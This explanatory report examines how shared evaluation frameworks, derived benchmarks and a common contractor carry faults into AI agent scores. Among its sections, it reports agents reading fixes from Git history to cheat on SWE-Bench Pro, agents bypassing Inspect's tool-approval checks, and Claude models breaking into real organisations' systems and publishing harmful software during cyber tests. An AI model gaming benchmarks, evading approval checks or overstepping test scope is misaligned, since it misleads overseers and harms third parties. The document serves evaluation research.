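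## How a fault in the Inspect framework can reach many benchmarks

The errors Liu found came from how particular benchmarks, scaffolds and logs fitted together. A fault inside a framework can spread further because every benchmark built on it runs the same code. Inspect is a useful example because many evaluators rely on it and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes a detailed list of the faults Inspect's maintainers fix.

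### Why evaluators adopt a common framework

Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models, had run tens of thousands of samples with its own framework before it switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. (In Inspect, a sample is one task from the dataset.) According to its post *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo switched because moving its evaluations into its partners' frameworks had been painful, and because it thought common problems, such as providing secure containers for agents, were better solved once and together.

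Apollo also considered the drawbacks. It would have less control over the design and might wait longer for new features. A general framework could also be more complicated and harder to debug than one built for Apollo's own needs. Moving the existing evaluations might take weeks and would bring "new bugs to discover and fix". Apollo decided the benefits outweighed these drawbacks, and hoped other organisations would also adopt Inspect as the default for sharing evaluations.

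UK AISI encourages the same kind of sharing within Inspect's collection of ready-made evaluations. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* tells contributors to avoid writing their own solver, scorer or metric if they can, because "Less code is better." This is sensible advice, since a widely used function has probably had more testing than a new one, but every evaluation that uses the function also inherits any fault in it.

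### Scorers that many benchmarks call

Two of Inspect's built-in scorers, `exact()` and `f1()`, compare the agent's answer with a stored target. `exact()` requires the two to match, and `f1()` gives partial credit for shared words. Both first normalise the text to remove differences that shouldn't matter, such as capitalisation and punctuation.

According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), a release on 6 October 2026 fixed a fault in both functions. If normalising a target left an empty string, the scorer gave a perfect score. This could happen, for example, if the correct answer was a single punctuation mark.

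Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and ten of them have targets like this. A strong model that would have got eight of the ten right gains two false passes, or 0.4 percentage points. A weak model that would have got three right gains seven, or 1.4 points. The fault raises both scores and narrows the gap between them by one point.

The maintainers fixed several other scoring faults in the months before:

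| Date of fix (2026) | What the scorer did before the fix | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Numeric matching found the target 5 inside the answer 25 | Too high |
| 8 August | `exact()` accepted "world hello" for "hello world" | Too high |
| 8 August | Numeric matching couldn't read amounts such as `\$20`, and could match a different number in the answer | Mostly too low |
| 16 August | Multiple-choice grading rejected "A, B, and C" because of the second comma | Too low |
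| 2 September | `pattern()` failed every answer if the search pattern had no marked group | Too low |
| 16 September | Multiple-choice grading failed letters in bold or mathematical formatting, such as `**B**` | Too low |
| 25 September | `f1()` didn't count repeated words properly | Either direction |

The effect of some of these faults depends on how a model writes. A model that usually puts its answer in bold could have lost marks on every benchmark that used the multiple-choice grader, while a model that writes plain letters would have lost none. Someone comparing their scores would have attributed the whole difference to knowledge, when part of it came from formatting.

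Reading the grades given by judge models caused more trouble. Inspect's built-in judges write out their reasoning and end with a line such as "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, and the scorer has to find that letter. UK AISI changed how the scorer does this five times between May and September 2026. One fix dealt with lowercase letters, which the scorer had silently counted as incorrect. Another dealt with judges that gave a final grade outside the permitted list. In those cases, the scorer had used an earlier grade from the judge's reasoning, even though that grade might have been only tentative. The September fix stopped the scorer from reading "GRADE: CI" as correct.

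The code that combines scores has had faults too. Inspect can report the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Until 16 May, it gave a task the maximum of 1.0 if fewer than k attempts had a usable score, so an agent's result could improve when a judge failed to return a verdict more often.

### Prompts, clicks and answer letters

Other faults change what the agent sees or does, so a score can be wrong even when the grader is correct. Until 9 October 2026, three common prompt functions could move a task's text after its images, even if the benchmark specified text first. UK AISI warned that baselines for affected evaluations may shift when someone reruns them.

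Since a release on 31 October, Inspect has rejected multiple-choice questions with blank options and raised an error. Previously, if the options were "red", a blank and "blue", the blank took the letter B and "blue" moved to C. If the answer key still gave B for "blue", a model that chose correctly was marked wrong. Until a fix in August, a doubled comma in a data file was enough to create such a blank. Inspect now also rejects a target of 0, which it previously read as option Z on questions with at least 26 options.

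A different problem affected agents that operate a computer. If an agent gave click coordinates outside the screen, Inspect clicked at the nearest edge. This could have pressed a button the agent didn't intend to press, and the agent would have seen no error message. Since 25 October, Inspect has rejected such clicks. The change could raise or lower scores, because an agent that misjudges coordinates can now correct itself but may use an extra turn.

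A fault in one of Inspect's shell tools, fixed on 30 August, could stop an agent from seeing any output for the rest of a session. This happened when the tool split a character that takes up several bytes, as many non-English characters do. The agent would probably have failed the task, and the failure would have looked like poor performance by the model.

Inspect also needs separate code for each company's models. Unlike a scorer fault, a fault in this code can affect a single model on every benchmark. Before a release on 23 May, for example, Inspect's general setting for reasoning effort had no effect on Claude 3.7 to 4.5 or Gemini 2.5, and Inspect gave no warning. An evaluator could have chosen high effort for every model in a comparison without knowing that some were running at their defaults.

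Two faults in Inspect could cause the wrong model to answer or grade a task. One, fixed in the 6 October release, affected how Inspect runs models from Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. If several requests ran at the same time, Inspect could answer them all with the first request's model and settings, so one model's answers could have counted towards another's score. The other, fixed on 29 September, could make Inspect use the wrong model to grade answers when an evaluator tested several models on one task.

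### Limits that don't carry over

A framework's defaults can change a score even if all its code works as intended. One example comes from scBench, a benchmark in which agents analyse data from single cells. A developer who moved its 30 public tasks to Inspect found that several ordinary settings meant different things in the two harnesses.

The original harness allowed 100 steps, each made up of one reply from the agent and the result that came back. The developer also set Inspect's message limit to 100, but Inspect counts the reply and the result as separate messages, so the agent had only about half as many turns. Inspect also kept only 16 kilobytes of a tool's output by default, while the original harness kept about a megabyte. An agent that printed a large table could lose part of it without an explicit error and continue with incomplete data.

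In the first version of the port, each Python call also started a new process, so data the agent had loaded in one call was gone by the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 9 of the 30 tasks in Inspect and 15 in the original harness. The developer blamed the difference mostly on how the port split up the tools, and reported that the scores were closer once the original scaffold ran inside Inspect. This is one person's account, and with only 30 tasks, some of the difference could be chance.

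The port had its own graders, so a fault in `exact()` would not have affected it. However, a benchmark with its own graders is still subject to the framework's limits.

UK AISI recommends having a capable model attempt the task to check that the limits are high enough. It notes that some models write a plan in one turn and call the tool in the next, so they need more turns for the same work. A tight turn limit can therefore make these models fail tasks they are able to do.

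Some limits have also cut off finished work. UK AISI reports that until 30 August 2026, Inspect could shorten a long submitted answer to the maximum size for tool output, so a grader would have seen only part of an answer that might have been complete. Inspect could also shorten a report twice if it came from a subagent (an agent to which the main agent delegates part of a task).

Default permissions can also change a task's difficulty. Since 16 September, Inspect's shell and text-editing tools have run as the container's default user rather than always as the administrator. This is safer, but if that user has few rights, an agent may no longer be able to install a package or edit a protected file. An old benchmark may therefore be harder when rerun with the new default. UK AISI kept an option to restore the old behaviour.

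### When the same four runs score one half or one third

Every harness needs a rule for handling runs that break. The UK AI Security Institute gives an example with four samples. The agent gets the first right and the second wrong, scoring the third causes an error, and the judge's verdict on the fourth is unreadable. Inspect leaves the third and fourth out of the average, so the accuracy is 1/2.

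Now suppose the third sample hits an error while the agent is still working. The evaluator can turn on the `score_on_error` option, which grades whatever the agent had done before the error. If the unfinished work fails grading, the sample counts as a failure and the accuracy becomes 1/3.

The result also depends on the version of Inspect. Before 8 July 2026, the built-in judges counted an unreadable verdict as an incorrect answer, so the original four samples would have given 1/3 instead of 1/2. UK AISI notes that until 17 July, scores from samples with errors appeared in the log but did not count towards the average. Before then, an evaluator who turned on `score_on_error` could see the third sample marked as a failure and still get an accuracy that left it out.

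The fairer treatment depends on what caused the error. If a cloud service went down, the agent shouldn't lose marks. If the agent filled the disk and crashed its own container, leaving the run out hides a real failure. Inspect can't always distinguish these cases.

The choice can make a large difference. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 40% chance of success, a 30% chance of an ordinary failure and a 30% chance of crashing the container:

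- If every crash counts as a failure, the score is 40%.
- If the harness retries each crash once and counts a second crash as a failure, the score is 52%.
- If the harness leaves all crashes out, the score is about 57%.

By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error. This is impractical for long agent evaluations, in which a few crashes are almost inevitable, so evaluators can allow some errors or have Inspect retry the affected samples. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that retries can skew results. If a certain kind of task tends to trigger a bug, the agent gets more attempts at those tasks. UK AISI recommends checking whether the results of retried samples differ significantly from those of the others.

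Evaluators also need to decide how to handle refusals. If a model provider's safety filter blocks a request, Inspect by default grades whatever the agent has produced, which will often fail. This is reasonable for a customer-service agent, but it can produce false fails in a test for dangerous skills. Evaluators can now choose to record refusals as errors instead.

Inspect reports how many samples it scored and how many it could not, but these counts can leave out missing verdicts when each task runs several times. The UK AI Security Institute explains that if a task has one correct run and one run without a verdict, the default average is 1.0 and the task counts as scored. The count of unscored samples stays at zero, although half of the runs have no verdict. To find the missing runs, a reader needs the individual scores in the log.

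### Which published scores changed?

The changelog is good evidence that these faults existed and that the maintainers fixed them. It is much weaker evidence about published results, because the entries for the October faults don't name a benchmark whose score was wrong or give the date each fault first appeared.

The `exact()` and `f1()` fault could have changed a published score only if a benchmark used one of these functions, at least one of its targets was empty after normalisation, and somebody published a result from an affected version. A benchmark whose answers are all place names would have been safe. The fault in the order of text and images could have affected more tasks at once, since it depended on the prompt function rather than on an unusual answer. But it might have changed few results if the models handled both orders equally well.

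Liu's audit went further by recomputing the scores and showing which leaderboard places changed. To do the same for a fault in an Inspect scorer, someone would have to find the saved logs and re-grade them, which Inspect has a command for. Re-grading can't correct for a fault in the prompt, a tool or a limit, so the evaluator would have to run the agent again.

The effect on published scores is much clearer in some older cases. In 2023, Hugging Face ranked open models on its Open LLM Leaderboard using a testing framework maintained by EleutherAI, a research group. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower there on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, than in Meta's own paper. The largest LLaMA model got about 49% in EleutherAI's version of the exam and about 64% in two others. The versions used different prompts and different ways of deciding which option the model had chosen.

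Later that year, the same leaderboard wrongly scored some answers on DROP, a reading test with many numerical answers. The framework didn't properly recognise a number followed by a line break. It also ended an answer at the first full stop, which cut decimals short. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard. Neither test involved agents, but both cases show that shared evaluation code can distort the published scores of many models at once.

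### Would separate harnesses be better?

Inspect's long list of fixes partly reflects how many people use and check the code, so the list alone doesn't show that Inspect is unreliable. A private harness may have just as many faults and no public record of them. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's harness, for instance, doubled many of its costs until an outsider examined the logs. If each benchmark had its own code for reading a judge's verdict, many would probably mishandle lowercase letters or unexpected grades, and someone would have to find and fix each case separately.

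This advantage is clearest in security, where a fix to Inspect protects every benchmark that uses the affected part, as soon as its users upgrade. Wang and colleagues had to repair ten benchmarks separately, and some of the flaws they found have also existed in Inspect. UK AISI reports that until 11 August 2026, a model's answer could run Python code on the evaluator's computer through Inspect's scorer for mathematical answers. A release in April made it harder for text in an agent's answer to pass for part of the judge's instructions. In September, the maintainers fixed a flaw that let agents make Inspect's own commands run a program planted in the container.

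Shared code also lets maintainers replace silent errors with visible ones. For example, the multiple-choice scorer used to mark a sample with no answer options as incorrect. Since September, it has raised an error, so anyone running the benchmark has to look at the broken question instead of getting a slightly lower score.

But mistaken changes spread just as easily. Inspect lets evaluators require approval before an agent uses certain tools. On 2 September, the maintainers closed a gap that let agents in a container bypass this approval. The new check also blocked legitimate calls if an agent presented a tool under a different name. On 17 September, they released a stopgap that allowed these calls but also let through calls that the check was supposed to block. They restored the protection on 25 September. Anyone who installed the stopgap and didn't upgrade again would still have the weaker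 check.

Frequent releases also make comparisons harder. UK AISI published 14 versions of Inspect in October 2026, so two teams that run the same benchmark a week apart may use different code. A team that stays on one version can compare its own results more easily, but it is left with that version's faults. A team that upgrades halfway through a project can rerun some earlier tests to see whether the new version changes the scores.

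Apollo's choice seems right for most evaluators, since few teams could find and fix this many faults on their own. But two laboratories that both use Inspect don't provide an independent check on its code, even if they get the same score. For important results, running at least a few tasks in a second harness is worthwhile. The scBench developer ran 13 tasks in both harnesses, and the conflicting results exposed the differences in message limits and output size.

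## How derived benchmarks, common task formats and shared contractors carry faults

Two benchmarks can have the same fault even if they run in different frameworks. One may reuse the other's tasks or copy its method of making them. Both may use the same task format, or the same company may have built both.

### What the SWE-bench family shares

Several benchmarks derived from SWE-bench reuse different parts of it. Verified and Lite are subsets of the original benchmark, so their tasks came with the original tests. Verified's screeners could remove bad tasks, but any weak test they overlooked stayed in. Verified and Lite also share the code that reads test results, so the fault Yu and colleagues found in it affected both leaderboards.

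SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual, Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench have their own tasks, so a wrong test in an original SWE-bench task doesn't carry over to them. All four include languages other than Python, the only language in the original. But their tasks were built by the same method, from bugs that public projects had already fixed, and a mistake in that method can be repeated without copying any code.

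### One leak in five benchmarks

In the best-documented example, an agent can read the fix in the Git history. Poolside encountered this fault in May 2026, when the score of a model still in training jumped 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. A score of about 64% would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger ones, but its scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly. The engineers found that the model was reading fixes in the history. Someone had reported this leak in SWE-Bench Pro the year before.

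Poolside then found the same leak in three related benchmarks, in different forms:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Later history | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Selected from SWE-bench | Readable in older images | Maintainers cleaned the official images |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | New | Later branches removed, tags left in | None among the fixes that Poolside lists |
| SWE-Bench Pro | New | Readable | Poolside submitted a fix, and CAIS made a sealed version |
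| Multi-SWE-bench | New | Readable | Poolside submitted a fix |
| SWE-PolyBench | New | Removed from the published images | The code that builds the images still leaves it in |

The Multilingual case shows how a repair can fall short. Git labels commits with branches, which mark lines of work, and tags, which usually mark releases. If a set-up script deletes the later branches but leaves the tags, an agent can still reach the code of a later release, which may include the fix it is being asked to write. The original SWE-bench had a similar problem because the maintainers' existing code for hiding later history missed some of it.

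SWE-PolyBench's published images are clean, but rebuilding them from the code brings the leak back. IQuestLab's images, by contrast, still had the leak because they were older than the repair.

Poolside does not establish whether these teams copied a faulty script or made the same mistake separately. It also does not report whether the maintainers accepted the fixes, though it praises them for responding quickly. The leak was still a problem in September, when Vaughan (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, summarised experiments by Zheng and colleagues in which the repositories again came with their full history.

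Moving to a newer benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily remove an old fault. When OpenAI gave up Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which had the same leak.

### The Harbor task format

A common format makes it easier to run many benchmarks with one program. In Harbor's format, which Terminal-Bench and many other task sets use, each task is a folder containing the written instruction, a container definition, a reference solution, a test script, and settings such as time limits. Harbor runs every task the same way. It builds the container, gives the agent the instruction, runs the test script when the agent finishes, and records the score the script writes.

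Inspect can run these folders too. UK AISI's *Evals*, the catalogue of evaluations for Inspect, includes more than 40 coding sets in Harbor's format. The smallest has two research tasks and the largest have 1,000 tasks each. The sets cover work that includes computer-aided design and data analysis.

Many of these sets began as separate benchmarks. A program called an adapter converts the original tasks into Harbor folders, and it can carry over their faults. Poolside had to send separate fixes to SWE-Bench Pro and its Harbor adapter, and to Multi-SWE-bench and its Harbor adapter.

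The catalogue lists two Harbor versions of SWE-Bench Pro, each with 731 tasks. The description of the CAIS version mentions an isolated history and a block on GitHub, but the description of Scale AI's version mentions neither. Someone who chooses by name alone could run the one with fewer listed protections and report the result as "SWE-Bench Pro".

Ports can also differ in which tasks they include. SWE-Lancer has 460 tasks in Inspect's own port and 463 in the Harbor port. Frontier-CS, a set of computer science problems, has 238 tasks in Inspect's port but 172 in Harbor's, which includes only the algorithmic problems.

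The parity tests for a port can be very small. The Harbor port of RExBench, a benchmark in which agents extend existing research, has two tasks, and its developers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each. The agent passed one task every time in both versions. On the other, it passed all three runs in Harbor and two of three in the original. An agent that succeeds two thirds of the time will pass three runs out of three about 30% of the time, so this difference could easily be chance. Three runs are also too few to rule out a moderate fault in the port.

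All these faults came from adapters or from the choice of tasks. A weakness in how Harbor runs tests could affect many more benchmarks. Terminal-Bench's tests ran in the container where the agent had worked, which is why the first repairs by Wang and colleagues barely helped. Other Harbor benchmarks that run tests in the agent's container may have the same weakness, but each would need to be checked separately because the task's test script and the agent's permissions also matter.

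Repairing many task sets at once is difficult because tasks have different requirements. Poolside tried blocking GitHub, but the harness needed it to install software for the agent and the tests. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to download a YouTube video, so cutting off the network would make it impossible.

A prompt change is easier to apply everywhere. According to Poolside, the Harbor team saw reward hacking on Terminal-Bench 2.0 fall drastically after adding an instruction against known ways of cheating. When Poolside tried a similar instruction on SWE-Bench Pro, its model cheated less but did not stop cheating entirely.

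### One contractor, four laboratories

Irregular is a Tel Aviv company with about 45 employees that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, its clients use the scores to judge how dangerous a model might be and which safeguards it needs. In 2026, models from four of the largest AI developers got into real organisations' systems during its tests:

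- Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. They involved four Claude models and seven runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular as the partner.
- OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that a model had entered a real website during one of Irregular's tests.
- Meta's case became public two days later. As Fortune (2026) reported, its model exploited a weakness in an outside system after Irregular had inadvertently given it internet access.
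- Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, adds that Irregular called all four developers' cases the same issue and had told them about it in late July.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises meant to stay inside a simulated network. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had instructions saying they had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Irregular's chief executive said in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Neither company checked that Irregular's environment matched Anthropic's prompt, which ruled out internet access.

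One scenario had a second fault, because the company name Irregular had invented for the target matched a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its staff normally check for such matches but missed this one because the domain was little known. Somebody could also register a matching domain after the test's release, so Irregular now plans to repeat the check before each run.

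Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents came from three different scenarios and the fourth from another challenge in the same environment. Irregular's description fits the matching name, but the open connection was the wider fault and lasted for months. Anthropic's earliest case dates from January, and Google's from May.

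Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular would not say in August whether the fault had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. About six weeks later, Google confirmed that it had been affected too. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that buyers should be able to find out whether their own runs used a faulty configuration. That requires evaluators to record the configuration behind every run.

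The fault may also have changed test scores. With internet access, an agent could find tools the test's designers had not meant it to have, or waste effort on the wrong target. Neither Anthropic's July report nor OpenAI's gives corrected scores. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, so the effect on averages may be small. But that figure covers only runs in which a model took harmful action, and models may have used the connection harmlessly in many others.

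The fourth Anthropic incident also involved a fault in Anthropic's own harness. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it couldn't finish, and tried to abort, but the abort command didn't work. According to Anthropic, the model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. If the command had worked, the run would probably have ended as an ordinary failure.

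### What the incidents show about each model

The four laboratories' reports of the same behaviour are weaker evidence that advanced models will attack real systems than four independent reports would be, because the models were all in one contractor's faulty environment and several of them found the same real domain. Constantin argues that one misconfigured environment points to a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four laboratories separately losing control of their models would point to the models' capability. Irregular also sees little in the incident that is specific to any model, because the site's security was so poor that most frontier models could exploit it.

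The open connection let all the models reach real targets, but it doesn't explain why they responded differently to signs that the targets were real. In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September after replaying parts of the transcripts. In a replay, researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a saved run, sometimes after changing the evidence it sees.

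Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic tested what would stop it:

| Evidence added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 still engaged with the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
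| An explicit note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% only read information. So Opus 4.7 seems to have responded to whether it had permission, and hardly at all to further evidence that the company was real.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it. In replays, it kept taking offensive actions even when researchers made the setting look more real, and stopped only when the evidence that it was real was unambiguous. Anthropic concludes that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

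Anthropic also restarted other models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, the lowest rate of the nine models, while Claude Opus 5 always held back. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Because the models faced the same situation, these differences are better evidence about each model than the original incidents. The evidence is still imperfect because the replays gave each model a history that another model had written. In the simulation, the newer models also took harmful actions only after stating that it was simulated.

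The replays also weakened an encouraging result. In July, Anthropic had said that its most recent model, an internal research model, stopped once it identified its target as real. When researchers restarted that model from the same point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of replays, so the original run was unusual.

Similar behaviour in a test that somebody else built is stronger evidence than another case from Irregular. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran in July, in which it deliberately gave agents internet access so that they had the tools of a real attacker. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. Anthropic has confirmed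 that the institute reported an incident with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in two separately built environments, one connected to the internet by mistake and the other on purpose.

However, both tests asked agents to capture a flag and ran models without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag, and UK AISI named the systems in and out of scope but did not explain how agents could use the internet. Unclear instructions may therefore have contributed in both cases, which would fit the replays in which an explicit prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 every time.

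## What shared faults do to agreement between results

When several benchmarks rank the same model first, their results count as separate evidence only if the benchmarks have different errors. If they share a harness, a grader or a contractor, one fault can produce the same wrong result in several of them.

### When errors change the order of two models

The formula given earlier for judge models works for any harness. With t for the true success rate, a for the false-pass rate among real failures and b for the false-fail rate among real successes, the reported score is

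t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a

Suppose one model completes 50% of the tasks and a better one completes 60%. For both, the harness marks a fraction a = 0.05 of failed attempts as passes and a fraction b = 0.20 of successful attempts as failures. The measured scores are then 42.5% and 50%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, but the better model is still ahead. Equal error rates multiply the true gap by 1 − a − b, here 0.75, so they preserve the order as long as a + b is less than 1.

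Now suppose b is 0.40 for the better model only, perhaps because it uses more turns and more often runs out of them. It then scores 0.38, below the weaker model's 0.425. Any false-fail rate above 0.325 for the better model would reverse the order. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a real case of unequal b, since Liu found that it left far more episodes ungraded for one scaffold than for the other.

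Combining benchmarks that share a fault can make a false result statistically significant. On one benchmark of 500 tasks, the weaker model's false lead of 4.5 points is about 1.5 standard errors, which a careful reader would attribute to chance. On three such benchmarks combined, the same lead is about 2.5 standard errors and passes the usual significance test.

### How many tests nine tests are worth

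Suppose n tests measure the same ability, each with some error, and someone averages their results. If the errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the average is 1/n of a single test's variance. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, it is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n instead. (This r has nothing to do with the rejection rate in the earlier formula for judges.) An average of m independent tests would have a variance of 1/m, so the n correlated tests are worth

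n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.3, nine tests count as 9/3.4, or about 2.6. Ninety tests would count as about 3.2, and no number of tests could count as more than 1/r, or 3.3. An r of 0.3 could arise if all the tests shared one source of error that made up 30% of each test's error variance.

The formula assumes all the tests are equally precise and every pair is equally correlated, but real benchmarks come in clusters. Two derivatives of SWE-bench probably share more errors with each other than either shares with a test of airline customer service. The average correlation can still give a usable overall figure, but it doesn't show which tests add new information. The formula also assumes errors scatter around the truth, so it doesn't cover a fault that shifts every score in the same direction.

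The correlation that matters is between errors, and it is easy to confuse with the correlation between scores. A high correlation between scores is no sign of trouble, since two good tests of the same ability should give similar rankings. Measuring the correlation between errors requires knowing the right answers. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for agent benchmarks, so the 0.3 is only an illustration.

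Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared the verdicts of nine judge models from seven families with human labels. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items each labeled by 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

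Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found shared errors among ten open-weight judges that compared pairs of answers. The errors had a correlation of 0.206, which makes the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent judges. In samples of 100 pairs, a test that treated every vote as independent gave a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as a single observation.

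These figures come from judges reading the same items. Agent benchmarks have different tasks, which should make their errors less alike, but they can also share containers, limits and scaffolds, which judges on a panel don't have. The judge figures therefore can't replace the missing r.

### Agreement that comes from the method

Psychological tests have the same problem. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes every test as a "trait-method unit". Its scores depend partly on the trait it is meant to measure and partly on the procedure. Variation from the procedure is called method variance, and it can make two tests with the same procedure agree even if they are meant to measure different traits.

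One of their examples is a 1937 study of laboratory animals. The experimenter measured hunger and thirst with an activity wheel and an obstruction box, in which an animal has to cross a barrier to get what it wants. The correlation between hunger and thirst was 0.54 in the box but 0.87 on the wheel, about as high as the correlation between repeated measurements of either one. The two drives may well be related, but the wheel made them look almost identical. Hunger on the wheel and hunger in the box had a correlation of only 0.48.

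Campbell and Fiske argue that separating the effect of a trait from the effect of the method used to measure it takes at least two traits and at least two methods. If scores for different traits measured by the same method agree more than scores for the same trait measured by different methods, the method is contributing a lot to the scores.

They also define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with many degrees in between. By this standard, matching scores from two laboratories that both use Inspect are stronger evidence of reliability than of validity.

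AI benchmarks show some evidence of method variance. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as being meant to measure the same thing. For example, one multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests ranked them more like other multiple-choice tests did than like refusal tests in which a judge model scores free-form answers.

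None of these benchmarks involved agents, and their designers didn't assign formats at random. If most tests of a subject use the same format, the comparison can't fully separate the effect of format from the effect of subject. The subject labels are also broad, so results from two tests labelled "reasoning" may disagree because the tests measure different skills.

A shared method doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared agent-safety benchmarks on 18 model endpoints and found a median correlation between benchmarks of only 0.22. Any faults the tests share were not enough to make their rankings match. But the low correlation doesn't rule out shared faults, because the tests may also measure different things.

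### How far the scaffold moves a score

Researchers have studied the scaffold more than any other part of an agent test's method, and their estimates of its effect differ widely. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

Epoch AI also compared four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The libraries use different prompts and different default temperatures, which control how random a model's replies are. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one of OpenAI's open models, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI notes that these differences were not statistically significant, and that scores varied about as much when it kept the same set-up. With 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard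 error of about three points. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* nevertheless presents the range as an effect of the configuration.

The company hosting the model made a much larger difference. According to The Decoder's description of Epoch AI's charts, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or shortened replies. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, which it normally avoids in its published scores, so many of the low scores were probably false fails. A fault like this can affect many benchmarks at once. An evaluator who ran five benchmarks through one bad provider could get five low scores that agreed with each other but were weak evidence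 about the model.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found smaller effects from scaffolds, which they call harnesses. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with a single tool. They also repeated unchanged runs, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

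On most of the remaining tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Differences between scaffolds were much larger with some models. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, but on the hard tasks it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The reruns also showed that a single run can mislead. With the DeepSeek model on the larger task set, all three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. That gap was statistically significant in the second run but not across both runs combined, so someone who had done only the second run would have reported a scaffold effect.

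Part of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from how well each scaffold was connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Their own study compared three mature products with the same step cap and no network access, so it suggests only that the choice among well-connected scaffolds usually makes little difference to the pass rate.

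Some of the largest published gaps between scaffolds come from HAL. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that on HAL's small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the SWE-Agent scaffold and 34% in HAL's Generalist. For o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 points. Liu's re-grade covered the Generalist only on the airline tasks, so it is unclear how much of these gaps comes from the scaffold's design and how much from a fault.

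*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that, across many benchmarks, estimated model effects span a range 5.2 times as wide as estimated scaffold effects. But it estimates a single effect for each scaffold across all models, so gains and losses like OpenCode's would largely cancel out.

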